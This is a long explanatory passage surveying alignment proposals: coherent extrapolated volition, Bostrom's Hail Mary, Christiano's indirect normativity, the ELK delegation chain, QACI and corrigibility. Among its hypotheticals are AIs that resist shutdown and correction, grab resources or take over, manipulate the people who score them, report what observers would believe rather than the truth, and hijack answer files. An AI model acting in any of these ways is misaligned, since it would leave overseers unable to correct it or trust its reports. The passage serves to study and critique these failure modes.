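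However, programmers who train an AI may not have to define friendliness. A parent can teach a child to recognise sarcasm without being able to define it. But the child may have learned only the tone of voice that usually goes with sarcasm, and the parent won't find out until somebody is sarcastic in a different tone.

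## Coherent extrapolated volition as a first step

Designers who can't define friendliness might have the AI rely on people's judgement instead. Because people are often badly informed, Yudkowsky proposes in his 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) that the AI rely on the judgement they would have if they knew more and had thought for longer.

CEV addresses only the choice of something good for the AI to do, and he didn't think this would be most of the work. He thought it was harder than keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself, which he considered relatively straightforward in theory, though this was nine years before he and Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle. He thought the hardest part was designing a framework for goals that doesn't wipe out humanity by accident.

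### Decisions and volitions

In Yudkowsky's example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for that one if he knew where the diamond was. To extrapolate his volition, the AI uses a model of Fred's mind to work out what he would want under better conditions.

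The paper names four such conditions. "Knew more" covers Fred's mistake about the boxes, and "thought faster" covers plans he would have preferred after another week of thinking. The third is that Fred were more the person he wishes he were. Suppose he wants to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes hatred never justifies killing. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, the AI doesn't count the killing as his volition. The fourth is that people had "grown up farther together", so the AI has to model how they would influence one another.

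People's present desires are a worse target than their extrapolated volition, because an AI could satisfy present desires by making people want very little. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommend theories based on ideal preferences instead. An AI that extrapolates from people as they were before it acted would gain nothing by changing what they want.

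Extrapolated people may still disagree. According to an entry on LessWrong, coherence means that the AI should act only on the parts of their extrapolated wishes that are consistent, not that those wishes are bound to be consistent. Agreement isn't a simple majority vote, since a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference entry that Yudkowsky edited, gives the example of people who all want to avoid being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the toppings alone.

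Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be more cautious about extrapolations that people today couldn't understand. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone destroying it. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

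### A first procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky uses the term "initial dynamic" for the procedure the programmers write. Its output could be a better procedure for extrapolating volition, a constitution, or something other than an AI. He hoped to ask it, "What should the code of a Friendly AI look like?"

Using coherent extrapolated volition as a first step is very close to giving an AI the goal "solve friendly AI", with a success criterion included. A solution counts if it is what people, suitably extrapolated, would choose to run. The programmers don't have to get the procedure exactly right, because a satisfactory first version can find a better one. But the first version must still be precise enough to run and good enough to answer extremely complex questions about what people want.

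Designing a first procedure is different from describing a good final world, which Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live". He suggests that the AI in such a world might enforce a few background rules that everyone can learn and leave people to run their own lives. He admits in the paper that he confused the two tasks when he first wrote it, and that his thinking changed within two days.

The difference matters for a rule such as "the AI acts only on broad agreement". This might be a good rule to live under, but in a first procedure it could make the programmers' mistakes permanent, because people would need broad agreement to remove the rule. Similarly, letting the AI fulfil each person's volition separately might be a good final arrangement, but nobody could then revise the rules for how those volitions interact. People could move from a collective procedure to an individual one, but not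 back.

### Which mistakes a later version can correct

The first procedure, D₀, chooses its replacement, D₁, which chooses D₂, and so on. The series settles when a version outputs itself. A mistake in D₀ does no lasting harm if a later version drops it in time. But if the mistake leads each version to choose a replacement that shares it, the series can settle with the mistake still in place. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points may lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard. He doesn't mind which one people end up with, as long as it gives them a good place to live, but the procedures can't provide a neutral test of whether it does.

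The programmers first have to turn "knew more" and "thought faster" into operations on a model of a mind. Yudkowsky pictures inserting knowledge, having the person think for a year, or seeing what they believe after fifty more years of growing up. The order in which someone meets the same arguments may change what they end up believing, so the programmers must also choose an order or a way to combine the results. Small omissions are probably correctable, because if D₀ leaves out some branch of science, people who know everything else may well ask for it. But if D₀ makes people more gullible as they think faster, they may be easily persuaded that this is the right way to think, and D₁ will have the same fault.

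Programmers can't avoid having to define "wiser" by telling the AI to ask wiser people what it means, since the AI would need a definition to find them. They can instead start with a simpler criterion, such as knowing more facts, and let better-informed people define wisdom for the next round.

The rule for settling disagreements is correctable only if the people who have power under it would agree to give that power up. Thomas Cederborg found a striking case in which they wouldn't, which Yudkowsky described in a 2023 addition to the Arbital entry. Suppose people's extrapolated selves bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, one of them chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose also that 1% of them would create a hell 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, failing to agree is worth

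0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is worse than nothing. They would do better to hand the 1% all the resources in exchange for a promise not to create the hell. The 1% could use the same threat to keep the rule. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject it, and wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

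Programmers also have to decide when extrapolation stops. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky suggests extrapolating far enough for people's wishes to agree, trying one other order of evaluation if they don't, and then giving up. Stopping too early is probably safer than stopping too late, because people extrapolated by one year can ask to be extrapolated further, while people extrapolated by a million years may have lost the values they would need to see that they had gone too far.

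The last choice is whether anyone may veto the result. The programmers must decide this beforehand, because the procedure can't correct the lack of a veto once its output has taken effect. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. This person could catch mistakes that every later version would inherit, but could also reject a good future because it was unfamiliar. For example, many Americans in 1800, including some who opposed slavery, would have been horrified by the America of 2000.

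Repeated vetoes would also let the judge shape the outcome. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers at least three tries but would be very reluctant to allow sixteen. According to the Arbital entry, if a project needed a dozen tries, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

### A group that only its own members would include

The choice of whose minds to extrapolate can also become permanent. In a hypothetical world of 100 people, ten live in a remote valley, and the first procedure must decide whether the next version will count them. Each of the ten strongly wants to be counted, with a weight of 10. Each of the other ninety slightly opposes it, with a weight of 1, because more voters would dilute their influence. These are their wishes after extrapolation, so learning more won't change them.

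| Whom the first procedure counts | Weight for including the ten | Weight against | Whom the next version counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 people | 100 | 90 | All 100 |
| Only the ninety | 0 | 90 | Only the ninety |
| Only the ninety, but nine of them care as strongly as the ten do | 90 | 81 | All 100 |

In the top row, the procedure confirms that everyone should count. In the middle row, the programmers leave the ten out, and every later version does the same because the only people who would have objected have no vote. Both results are stable, and the procedure runs as designed in both. It corrects the programmers' mistake only in the bottom row, where enough of the ninety care about the ten.

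The Arbital entry defends leaving out other mammals by arguing that the procedure will correct the error. If almost everyone would want animals counted after thinking it over, their extrapolated volitions will count animals. If not, the entry concludes, counting them wasn't right. The second half of this argument fails in the valley case, because whether it was "right" to count the ten depends on whether the programmers counted them at the start.

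Counting everything isn't a neutral choice either. Animals' extrapolated wishes might be so strange that people regret including them, and the animals could then vote to stay included. The entry also suggests that a few people who care strongly about animals should be enough to protect them, as in the bottom row. That is a reasonable hope, but the animals would depend on somebody else's goodwill.

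Yudkowsky would extrapolate the volition of everyone now alive, including small children and tribes that have never heard of AI. One reason he leaves out animals and the dead is political: they can't protest or withdraw their support. A commenter replied that others could argue for weighting people by their present influence, or for including everyone who has ever lived, and saw no strong reason for people to agree on any one of these options. The political reason is also worrying because groups that can't protest may be the least likely to be included later.

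### Disagreement that survives reflection

People's values may not converge even if they know all the facts. Yudkowsky argues that many disagreements depend on factual errors or on impulses people would rather not have, and that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. For example, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast wanted opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everybody well. This analogy is hopeful, but it isn't evidence. If people's wishes don't cohere, he wants the AI to conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in this sense, and to stop. That failure would be safe, but people would still have no friendly AI.

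Partial agreement may not be enough, since everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips and still disagree about which procedure should replace the first one. The majority might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky concedes that a selfish 80% could vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, but he refuses to write a bill of rights into the procedure because he believes that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

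Several recent papers reject the idea that there is a single answer to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects to the assumption that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help it discover. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) makes a similar criticism and adds that CEV gives people's idealised wishes precedence even if nobody can ever fully know them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims at human flourishing without assuming that it has a coherent endpoint. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues would replace preferences with standards suited to an AI's social role, such as that of an assistant. Everyone affected would negotiate these standards.

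Negotiated standards seem better suited to AIs that work among people, who can renegotiate when something goes wrong. They help less with an AI powerful enough to settle the future before the negotiations finish. A defender of CEV could also say that extrapolated people might choose negotiated standards, but that wouldn't satisfy a critic who denies that extrapolated people should have the final word.

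### Choosing what counts as an improvement

Even if everyone's values converged, someone would have to choose the conditions under which they did. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so an AI can satisfy expressed preferences by shaping what people come to want. Extrapolation has the same problem, because whoever decides which arguments the simulated people hear and whom they grow up with partly decides what they will value.

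Yudkowsky grants that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He argues that people who disagree about values may still accept a method. The Arbital entry compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but trust the same experiments. The comparison is only partly helpful, because extrapolated values may depend on the method used to extrapolate them, whereas the electron's mass doesn't depend on which experiment the scientists choose.

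*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations instead of their flaws, describes CEV as "volitional all the way down". A CEV agent would deceive if it concluded that idealised people would approve of some kindly deception. The paper proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, with room for different values above it. Extrapolation already requires accuracy and competence, and people can test an AI for both today. The floor could prevent some of the worst inherited mistakes, but no later version could revise it, and Yudkowsky was trying to avoid that kind of permanent choice.

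In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Cortese (2014) objects that building any agent that decides humanity's fate would be unethical, even if the method worked. Yudkowsky imagined CEV as emergency first aid, with people's actual votes counting for more as they grew wiser. That answers part of the objection, but the procedure would still determine when people were wise enough.

### Building it

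Nobody can implement CEV as stated. Yudkowsky thought that writing it as an ordinary computer program was "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" and expected to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent. The Arbital entry describes at least three layers: a system that learns goals, an AI built on that system that does what people know they mean, and CEV, which people would then tell the AI to carry out. Designers who had built the first two layers would already have done much of what Bensinger thought a solution to friendliness required.

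The extrapolation might not need much detail, however. Yudkowsky suggests that it could be enough to be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated people would agree on something. Even a rough model may raise a moral problem, since a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be conscious. A ban on conscious simulations could bias the results, particularly about which simulations count as conscious.

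Other researchers have tried smaller forms of idealisation than defining a person's long reflection mathematically. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide users through a dialogue about their values before an AI learns from the answers. People do the reflecting themselves, so the AI doesn't have to predict the result, but their reflection is limited to what they can work out in a conversation. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects AIs to face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them.

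### Borrowing values from other superintelligences

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) describes a trade-off between how easy a goal is to install and how safe it is. Calculating as many digits of pi as possible is a fairly easy goal to program, but a superintelligence with that goal probably wouldn't be safe. CEV might be safe, but it was far beyond anyone's ability to code. He therefore looks for simpler goals that have some chance of an acceptable outcome.

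His Hail Mary, named after a desperate long pass in American football, points the AI at the values of other superintelligences that may exist elsewhere in this universe or in others. In one version, the AI works out what program an alien superintelligence would tell it to run if asked for instructions, then runs that program. Designers could leave the difficult work of encoding values to the alien, which might reply with a working version of CEV.

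The designers would still have to write code that finds superintelligences in the AI's model of the world and defines how each would answer a message it never receives. They would also want to select aliens whose values are friendly to people. Bostrom thinks an exact filter for this would be very hard to program, so he suggests selecting by a trait that may correlate with friendliness, such as how the alien AI originated. The designers would again need a test for friendliness, and it would have to work on minds they had never met.

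Another version relies on acausal trade, in which two agents that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. Designers give the AI a minor wish for alien superintelligences to build a "cookie", such as a particular small data file. The aliens can build it very cheaply, and in return the AI gives them some influence over what it does here. Leaving out a tiny extra term, the AI's utility is

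U = U₁(1 + γU₂),

where U₁ measures its main goal, U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that build the cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter.

Bostrom imagines an AI whose main goal goes wrong, so that its goal is to make paperclips. It controls 10¹¹ galaxies, and γ is 0.1. Persuading 1% of the aliens to build cookies multiplies its utility by 1.001, which should be worth giving up about 10⁸ galaxies. Bostrom says 10⁹, but his formula gives 10⁸. He then assumes that the aliens capture 1% of the gains from trade, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1% of the influence within that group. People would end up with about a hundred galaxies, rather than the thousand he calculates.

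A hundred galaxies would still be a very good result after a failed attempt at friendliness. The more serious doubts are whether such aliens exist, whether they would trade, and whether some of them want things that people would hate. Bostrom presents the idea only as a second-best option in case nobody works out how to implement CEV in time.

### A limited task first

Yudkowsky came to think that CEV was too hard for a first attempt. According to the Arbital entry, the first AI should carry out limited tasks that people give it, and CEV might be a target that everyone in the project could accept for the second. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* says that starting with limited tasks might be safer because the AI can ask questions before and during a task, needs only enough power to finish, and can stop when the task is done. Describing how to cure cancer without harming patients is still difficult,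 but it may be much easier than describing everything people value.

The main disadvantage of a task-directed AI is that the people in charge could be tempted to misuse it for as long as it ran, whereas a finished CEV would take no orders from its programmers.

Commenters debate how much easier the limited AI would be to build. One, apparently Yudkowsky, thinks it more likely than not that something like CEV would be far harder. He leaves some probability that almost all the difficulty lies in making an AI stable and getting it to do anything people specify. In that case, CEV would be only 1% harder, much as the critic of the confinement proposal had guessed.

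The other participant prefers an AI that predicts what instructions people would give and asks them only occasionally, because one that had to ask every time would soon be impractically slow. He argues that its errors would mostly be harmless, since predicting that people won't order their own deaths doesn't take a subtle grasp of human values. The first participant worries that the AI might find an extreme plan that people really would approve by mistake, so that it could kill them without making a false prediction. He also thinks an AI can try to keep all its side effects small, and report the large ones, without predicting which ones people would consider harmful.

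A task-directed first AI wouldn't have to solve friendliness. Its task would be to remove the immediate danger, so that people would have more time to work on CEV or find something better.

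## A goal defined by what a person would conclude after long reflection

Yudkowsky thought nobody could hope to write coherent extrapolated volition as an ordinary computer program. A similar goal might be easier to write if it referred to one person instead of all humanity. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to state such a goal in mathematics without listing any values. His attempt is a fairly direct test of the replier's 2015 argument that anyone who could state "solve FAI" precisely would have done most of the work of building a friendly AI. Christiano had already stated something close to it, and he didn't consider the problem of controlling AI solved.

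He explained his reasons in *formalizing value extrapolation*, a short LessWrong post about the essay. He wanted more philosophical insight before anyone fixed a definition of human values. But because a catastrophe might be coming, he thought people should focus on avoiding death and delegate what philosophy they could to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

### From brain scans to a single number

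The designers start with recorded data about one person, such as brain scans, which they don't have to understand. They define H, a model of the person, as whatever a search through all possible computer programs would pick as the best explanation of the data. Nobody has to run this search, because the definition only has to determine what it would find.

The designers then describe T, an imaginary computer with unlimited memory, as a setting in which the modelled person can think. Christiano says the standard mathematical definition of a computer would be enough to specify T, as would a precise specification of the programming language Python with no memory limit. The person reads what T displays and types replies. They can run any program, including simulations of colleagues, pleasant surroundings or whole worlds. When they have finished thinking, they type a number between 0 and 1, which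 is the AI's utility.

In simplified symbols, with D for the data:

H = the simplest program that reproduces D

yₜ = H(x₁, …, xₜ) and xₜ₊₁ = T(y₁, …, yₜ)

U = the number that H types at the end

Here x₁ is an opening message, yₜ is what the person types at step t, and xₜ₊₁ is what the computer displays next. The AI chooses the action with the highest expected value of U.

U is a fixed number, and its definition never mentions the real world, so it isn't obvious how an AI could raise it. The simulated person can connect U to the AI's actions by using T to simulate the real world with the AI in it, seeing what the AI does, and choosing the number accordingly. The AI doesn't know the number, but it knows that the number depends on its own choices, because the person will examine a copy that makes the same ones. Christiano hoped the person could control the AI's behaviour in detail this way,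 for example by rewarding it for replacing itself with a different sort of agent.

As far as Christiano knew, this was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without caveats or restrictions. He also wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. The standard is low, but "maximise paperclips" and "maximise the share of wishes that come true" both fail it. Anyone who thinks Christiano's goal would end badly has to argue why, and he hoped that a precise target would make the arguments more concrete.

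### Why the person has to reflect

Designers might instead try to infer someone's values from their past choices. In a later forum debate, Christiano objected that people have conflicting preferences, which change as they think, so their choices don't reveal one fixed set. He and his opponent discussed a committee whose members haven't yet found a good compromise. Watching them vote won't reveal that compromise unless the observer works out what they would agree on after more discussion. Christiano's approach uses the result of that further discussion as the goal. This requires predicting what people would do as they reflect, but not a theory of which of their earlier choices were mistakes.

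His opponent was more hopeful about inferring values. People who discover a bias in themselves usually say it was stupid to do one thing and they should have done another, not that they have no idea what they want. This suggests they have values an observer could find. The opponent also said that designers who can specify a success criterion for research into human psychology can put it in the AI's goal and leave the research to the AI. Christiano's definition does this for moral philosophy, since a conclusion counts as correct if the person reaches it.

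### Acting before the answer is known

One commenter on the LessWrong post thought the plan relied on an army of simulated people running on hardware that didn't exist, and compared it to solving global warming by first building a city on the moon. The reply was that the AI only has to reason about how the simulation would probably turn out, without ever running it, and could start doing so on weak hardware.

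Suppose the AI is considering whether to cure a disease by putting a drug in the water supply without telling anyone. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the person would end up scoring this at 0.9, and a 40% chance that they would score it at 0.1. The expected score is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

If asking for volunteers would score about 0.7 whichever way the reflection ends, the AI asks for volunteers. It can therefore act sensibly without knowing the outcome.

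The danger is greatest at the start, when the AI may know very little about U. If every plan looks equally likely to score well, the AI has no reason to preserve anything, but it has a reason to acquire computers, which will help with whatever U turns out to reward. One commenter warned that the AI might use up the universe working out what the person would say. Another coined the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for a system whose goal is correct but so hard to make explicit that the system may do enormous damage before understanding it.

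Somebody replied that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over the world could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. That seems right if the AI has even a rough idea of what people are like. A small chance that the person would object to the destruction of humanity should be enough to make the AI careful, because the person could give that outcome a very low score and the AI would give up comparatively little by sparing people. But the definition of U may be a poor source of that rough idea.

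### A precise goal that explains nothing

A commenter showed this with a cryptographic hash, a short string that anyone can calculate from a file but from which nobody can feasibly recover the file. Suppose the designers give the AI a hash of the brain scans instead of the scans, and add a step to the definition of H that tries every possible file until one matches the hash. The new definition picks out the same person as the old one, and U is the same number, so torturing people is as bad under the new definition as under the old one. But the AI can't discover this from the definition unless it can break the hash.

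Christiano answered that the AI could still notice that people predict one another well, and either use their methods or ask them. The commenter objected that the AI would need a usable model of people before it could use their methods, and wondered what it would ask, given that nobody can formally define torture. The commenter conceded that the original scans might contain enough information to build such a model, but doubted that the AI could build it with the computing power it was likely to have at first.

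Language models have since learned a good deal about people from text, which makes Christiano's answer more plausible than it was in 2012. An AI that had read widely would know that people hate torture, but it would still have to work out that an enormous mathematical expression in its goal refers to a person, and that what it has read applies to that person. The designers could tell it so, which would be useful evidence, but the AI would still have to judge whether the expression refers to the person they had in mind. Christiano came to treat this as a basic concern about the 2012 version, because an AI able to acquire power might not be able to reason about such an abstract definition of utility.

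### Letting the AI in

The AI can act in the real world, but its only goal is to get a high number from simulated people, who care about the real world but can't affect it. One commenter saw this as a trade like the one Bostrom hoped to make with distant superintelligences, in which the AI makes the real world good and the simulated people give it a high number in return. But here the designers choose the trading partner, so human values might shape almost the whole universe instead of a small share of it.

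Another commenter pointed out that an AI designed to get a high score could do whatever would lead the simulated person to adopt a scoring rule that is easy to satisfy. For instance, it could write a persuasive essay on the surface of the moon if the person will look at the moon in their simulation. On further thought, the commenter considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

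The best reply was that the simulated people don't have to look at the AI. If they write the scoring rule without running the AI or anything resembling it, the AI can't influence what they write. It can still affect how well the world scores under the rule, which is what the designers want. A student can likewise earn a higher mark by writing a good exam paper, without influencing the marking scheme. The simulated people have to be careful about what they run anyway, because they could accidentally build some other unfriendly AI on their unlimited computer.

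But Christiano expected the person to simulate the AI eventually, once they were powerful enough to do it safely, because they control the AI by watching it. The definition doesn't specify when they are ready, so the person has to decide. They can take a thousand years to do so, but they can't undo a mistake, because U is whatever they finally type.

Agents other than the designers' AI might also influence the person. *an argument against indirect normativity* is a discussion of an objection that the participants mostly call X. One of them hinted that it combines Christiano's idea with "basilisks", the forum's word for thoughts that give a hypothetical agent leverage over whoever thinks them. The obvious combination is blackmail. A person with unlimited computing power can model an agent in enough detail to find out that it would do something terrible unless they typed the number it wanted.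 Another participant agreed that X was a weakness of the approach. A sensible person might ignore all such threats, but they would have to get this right without help, too.

### Alone with an unlimited computer

Early in the discussion, someone asked how intelligent the person must be for the plan to work. A village fool presumably wouldn't be intelligent enough, and it isn't obvious that a reasonably intelligent person would be. Christiano answered about the AI's intelligence instead, saying that if people can roughly predict how the process would end, an equally intelligent AI should be able to as well. This assumes that the process works, and for the reasons people think it does.

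Somebody shut in a box for life to answer one moral question might become resentful or ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano thought the unlimited computer made this less likely, since the person could begin by building a pleasant place to live and finding company, perhaps copies of themselves or people recovered from a simulation of Earth. But a commenter pointed out that small early choices about this environment could change the person's character and everything they decided later. Someone who can create any pleasure at will may also put off the work forever.

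Christiano himself pointed out that the person would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation, because nobody has an infinitely powerful computer. He expected that in their place he would change his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. A selfish person might then decide that the AI should serve the simulated people instead of the real ones. A humane person might refuse to simulate Earth because its history contains so much suffering, and would then lose the most obvious way to check what the AI would do.

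If the person starts a program that never finishes, T never replies and U has no value. The designers could catch most accidents by stopping any program after a million simulated years, but Christiano wanted the person to eventually be able to run programs of any length. A commenter proposed giving T an instruction that reveals whether a program will ever stop. No real computer can determine this for every program. T could, because it is imaginary, but the instruction would make U even harder for the AI to reason about.

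Requiring the answer to be a number also builds in assumptions about ethics. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post that discusses Christiano's proposal, notes that the proposal starts from consequentialism, the view that what matters about an action is its results. The post suggests that people choose this view partly because it is the easiest ethical theory to teach a computer. A LessWrong commenter doubted that a single real number could express everything people care about. The person inside T may reject consequentialism after a century's thought, but they will still have to express that conclusion as a number for an AI to maximise. They could use the number to reward the AI for turning itself into some other kind of system, which would answer much of the objection if it worked.

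### Ten bits

Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of data, so the search for H needs a rule for preferring some to others. The usual rule gives an n-bit program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which favours shorter programs. This works well in science, where the aim is to predict more data of the same kind, but the designers need the rule to find a particular person.

Suppose the program that really models the person is n bits long, and a rival that fits the data equally well is 10 bits shorter. The rival's weight is

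2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁰⁾ = 2¹⁰ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1,024 × 2⁻ⁿ.

A rival program 10 bits shorter than the person's counts 1,024 times as much. If the definition takes the simplest program, the person has no influence. If it averages over programs by weight, the person has slightly less than 0.1% of the influence. Ten bits is a very small difference, because a program that models a human brain would probably be at least billions of bits long. Longer rivals also matter if there are enough of them. A program 10 bits longer than the person's has only 1/1,024 of its weight, but 1,024 such programs together have as much weight as the person's.

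More data helps only if the person's program predicts it better than the rival does. If the rival gives each new scan half the probability that the person's program gives it, each scan halves the rival's relative weight, so ten scans cancel its advantage and ten more put the person's program 1,024 times ahead. But no scan can distinguish two programs that agree about everything a scanner records. One might be the person's program, and the other a cruder model that behaves like the person for a few weeks of ordinary life but produces nonsense after a century with an unlimited computer. The designers can't collect data about that century.

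A rival program could describe a different universe, perhaps with short and simple laws, whose inhabitants have worked out that somebody is running this kind of search. They could reproduce the brain scans exactly, to take the person's place and type a number that suits them. This sounds far-fetched, and nobody knows how much weight such programs would have. But a superintelligence would be acting on the result, so the designers would need some reason to think the weight was small.

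### Delegating a day at a time

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, proposed another definition in its report on eliciting latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI to answer questions truthfully from what it knows, including things people can't see for themselves. The definition assumes that someone has solved this problem for simple questions that people can understand.

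Suppose a woman uses such an AI to look at possible futures. She can't judge what the universe should be like in a million years, but she can judge the next 24 hours, including whether she stays safe and whether anyone manipulates her. She can also choose whom to trust with the next judgement. Usually she would choose herself tomorrow, though she might choose someone wiser or someone who will outlive her. That person judges the following day and chooses the next delegate. Over a century, this takes about 36,500 daily judgements. If all goes well, the later delegates understand far more than the first and can say what they want in the long run. The AI's utility depends on their opinions.

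The AI has to predict how people will react to their lives, which it should be good at, and what will happen in the world, which any AI capable of seizing power must be able to do. It no longer has to reason about an infinite computer or a search through all programs. The delegates also live in the real world, under the AI's protection, so they are less likely to reach strange conclusions. Ideally they couldn't tell that they were helping to define a utility function, because they would just be saying what they wanted for their own future.

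One objection was that the chain may lead through unlikely futures, which an AI has no practical need to understand and may predict badly. Christiano hoped to keep the delegates very similar to people who would actually exist. A more awkward objection is that people who discover that something went wrong in their past have a reason to say that everything is fine, because if they report the problem, the AI may choose a different future in which they never exist. Christiano thought it wasn't clear how to deal with this.

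The definition also depends on truthful answers, and the report doesn't claim to show how to get them. In one example, a security system guarding a diamond has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe in 2% of cases, but is gone in half of those. People who train an AI to answer questions reward answers that look right to them, so the AI may learn to report what a person watching the cameras would believe. That answer is wrong whenever the sensor readings are false. The woman in the chain would then approve a day on which something terrible happened out of her sight.

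### Questions that nobody asked

Tamsin Leake's proposal, QACI, returns to the earlier ambition of writing the whole goal in mathematics. The name stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval", according to *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*. The interval is a stretch of real time in which a person receives a computer file containing a question, works on it, and saves an answer in another file. The AI's goal refers to the answer the person would have saved if the first file had contained a different question.

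In the version by Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, the first of these hypothetical questions could be "return a good scoring of actions". The person replies with a piece of mathematics, which yields a function u that gives every action open to the AI a score from 0 to 1. Writing r(q′) for the answer that would have followed the question q′, and q′₀ for the first question, the scheme is roughly

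u = the scoring function that r(q′₀) defines,

and the AI looks for the action a with the highest expected u(a). The person doesn't have to finish in one go. Their answer can refer to the answers to further hypothetical questions, so they can pass notes to another version of themselves and spread a long reflection over many intervals. Each version spends its interval in something close to an ordinary working day, which is easier to picture than a century alone with an infinite computer.

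QACI needs no brain scans, but it has to find two files in the universe, starting from mathematics alone. Leake and Persson do this with pairs of programs. One program takes a complete state of the world and separates the file from everything else. The other puts the world back together with a different file in the same place. Simpler and faster pairs get more weight. The designers also give the AI two very large sets of observations, one made before the question and one after it, so it can tell which of many possible worlds it is in.

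Their suggested weighting is even harsher on long programs than the usual rule. A program n bits long that runs for s steps gets a weight proportional to

1 / (2ⁿ × (s + 1))².

Because of the square, a rival that is 10 bits shorter and equally fast counts over a million times as much. A longer running time reduces a rival's weight, and this one would lose its advantage if it took about 1,024 times as many steps. This penalty may help against rivals that have to simulate a whole universe before they reach the file, but finding the real file also requires simulating a universe.

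Leake and Persson try to guard against someone deliberately creating copies of the question file elsewhere, in the hope that the mathematics would pick out a copy instead of the original. Their method prefers the matching state of the world that is closest in time to where the search starts. Each answer must also carry a signature, a string of 2³¹ bits (about 268 megabytes) calculated from the question and the answer, so that the search doesn't accept an unrelated file as the reply. The definition has many unfamiliar parts, and one commenter couldn't see any purpose in this one.

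These measures protect the search for the files but not the person who writes the answer. In another discussion of QACI, someone imagined a stranger building an AI that wants paperclips during one of the hypothetical intervals. The AI realises where it is, breaks into the answer file and writes "make as many paperclips as possible". The proposer conceded that this could happen and had to hope it wouldn't. Even without interference, the goal QACI produces depends on what the person at the computer wants. If that person wanted a universe full of diamonds, the AI's goal would be to make diamonds.

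It may also matter whether the goal scores actions or worlds. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on whether people can leave decision theory to an AI, compares a utility U(w) over worlds with a utility U′(a) over actions, each defined by a person's judgments after idealised reflection. With U′(a), the person can settle how to choose under uncertainty during the reflection, so the designers don't have to settle it beforehand. Christiano wasn't sure U′(a) would be adequate, because maximising the value of the world might be a useful principle for organising the AI's whole design. Leake and Persson considered returning a utility function over worlds and couldn't see that it would help.

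### What the designers still have to do

Christiano's definition is good evidence against the claim that stating "solve FAI" precisely is most of the work of building a friendly AI. He stated a goal of that kind without deciding what is good for people or what makes one person wiser than another. He also needed no separate test of whether a solution is correct, because the person's final answer is correct by definition. That answer could still be bad, but designers can debate whether to trust a particular person's judgement without first having a theory of value.

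The remaining difficulty now lies in parts of the definition that have little to do with ethics. One commenter on the 2012 proposal divided the work into two parts. The setting in which the simulated people think doesn't have to be perfect, because they can improve it as they learn. But the way the AI finds their conclusions and acts on them has to be right from the start, since nobody will be able to stop the AI and correct it. A mistake of 10 bits in locating the person belongs to the second part. The simulated people couldn't correct it, because the AI would be acting on somebody else's conclusions.

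The proposals also leave open how an AI would come to have such a goal. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023) describes a plan by Orthogonal, the research group behind QACI, to build a formal goal and an AI that takes a formal goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. The published mathematics covers the goal and assumes the AI. Today's language models have no place where designers could enter U, and a model that could describe Christiano's definition perfectly might still not choose actions to increase the number it defines.

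## An AI that wants to be corrected

An AI with a mistaken goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, so each proposal so far has some part that designers must get right before the AI starts. Designers might avoid this requirement by choosing a first goal that leaves people able to repair everything else. They could then ask the AI to help them work out friendliness, and change the AI if its help turned out to be bad.

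Researchers call an AI corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents by default have a reason to resist shutdown and changes to their preferences. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, takes this definition from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. The survey compares an incorrigible AI to an employee who ignores criticism and is crafty enough to prevent the company from firing him.

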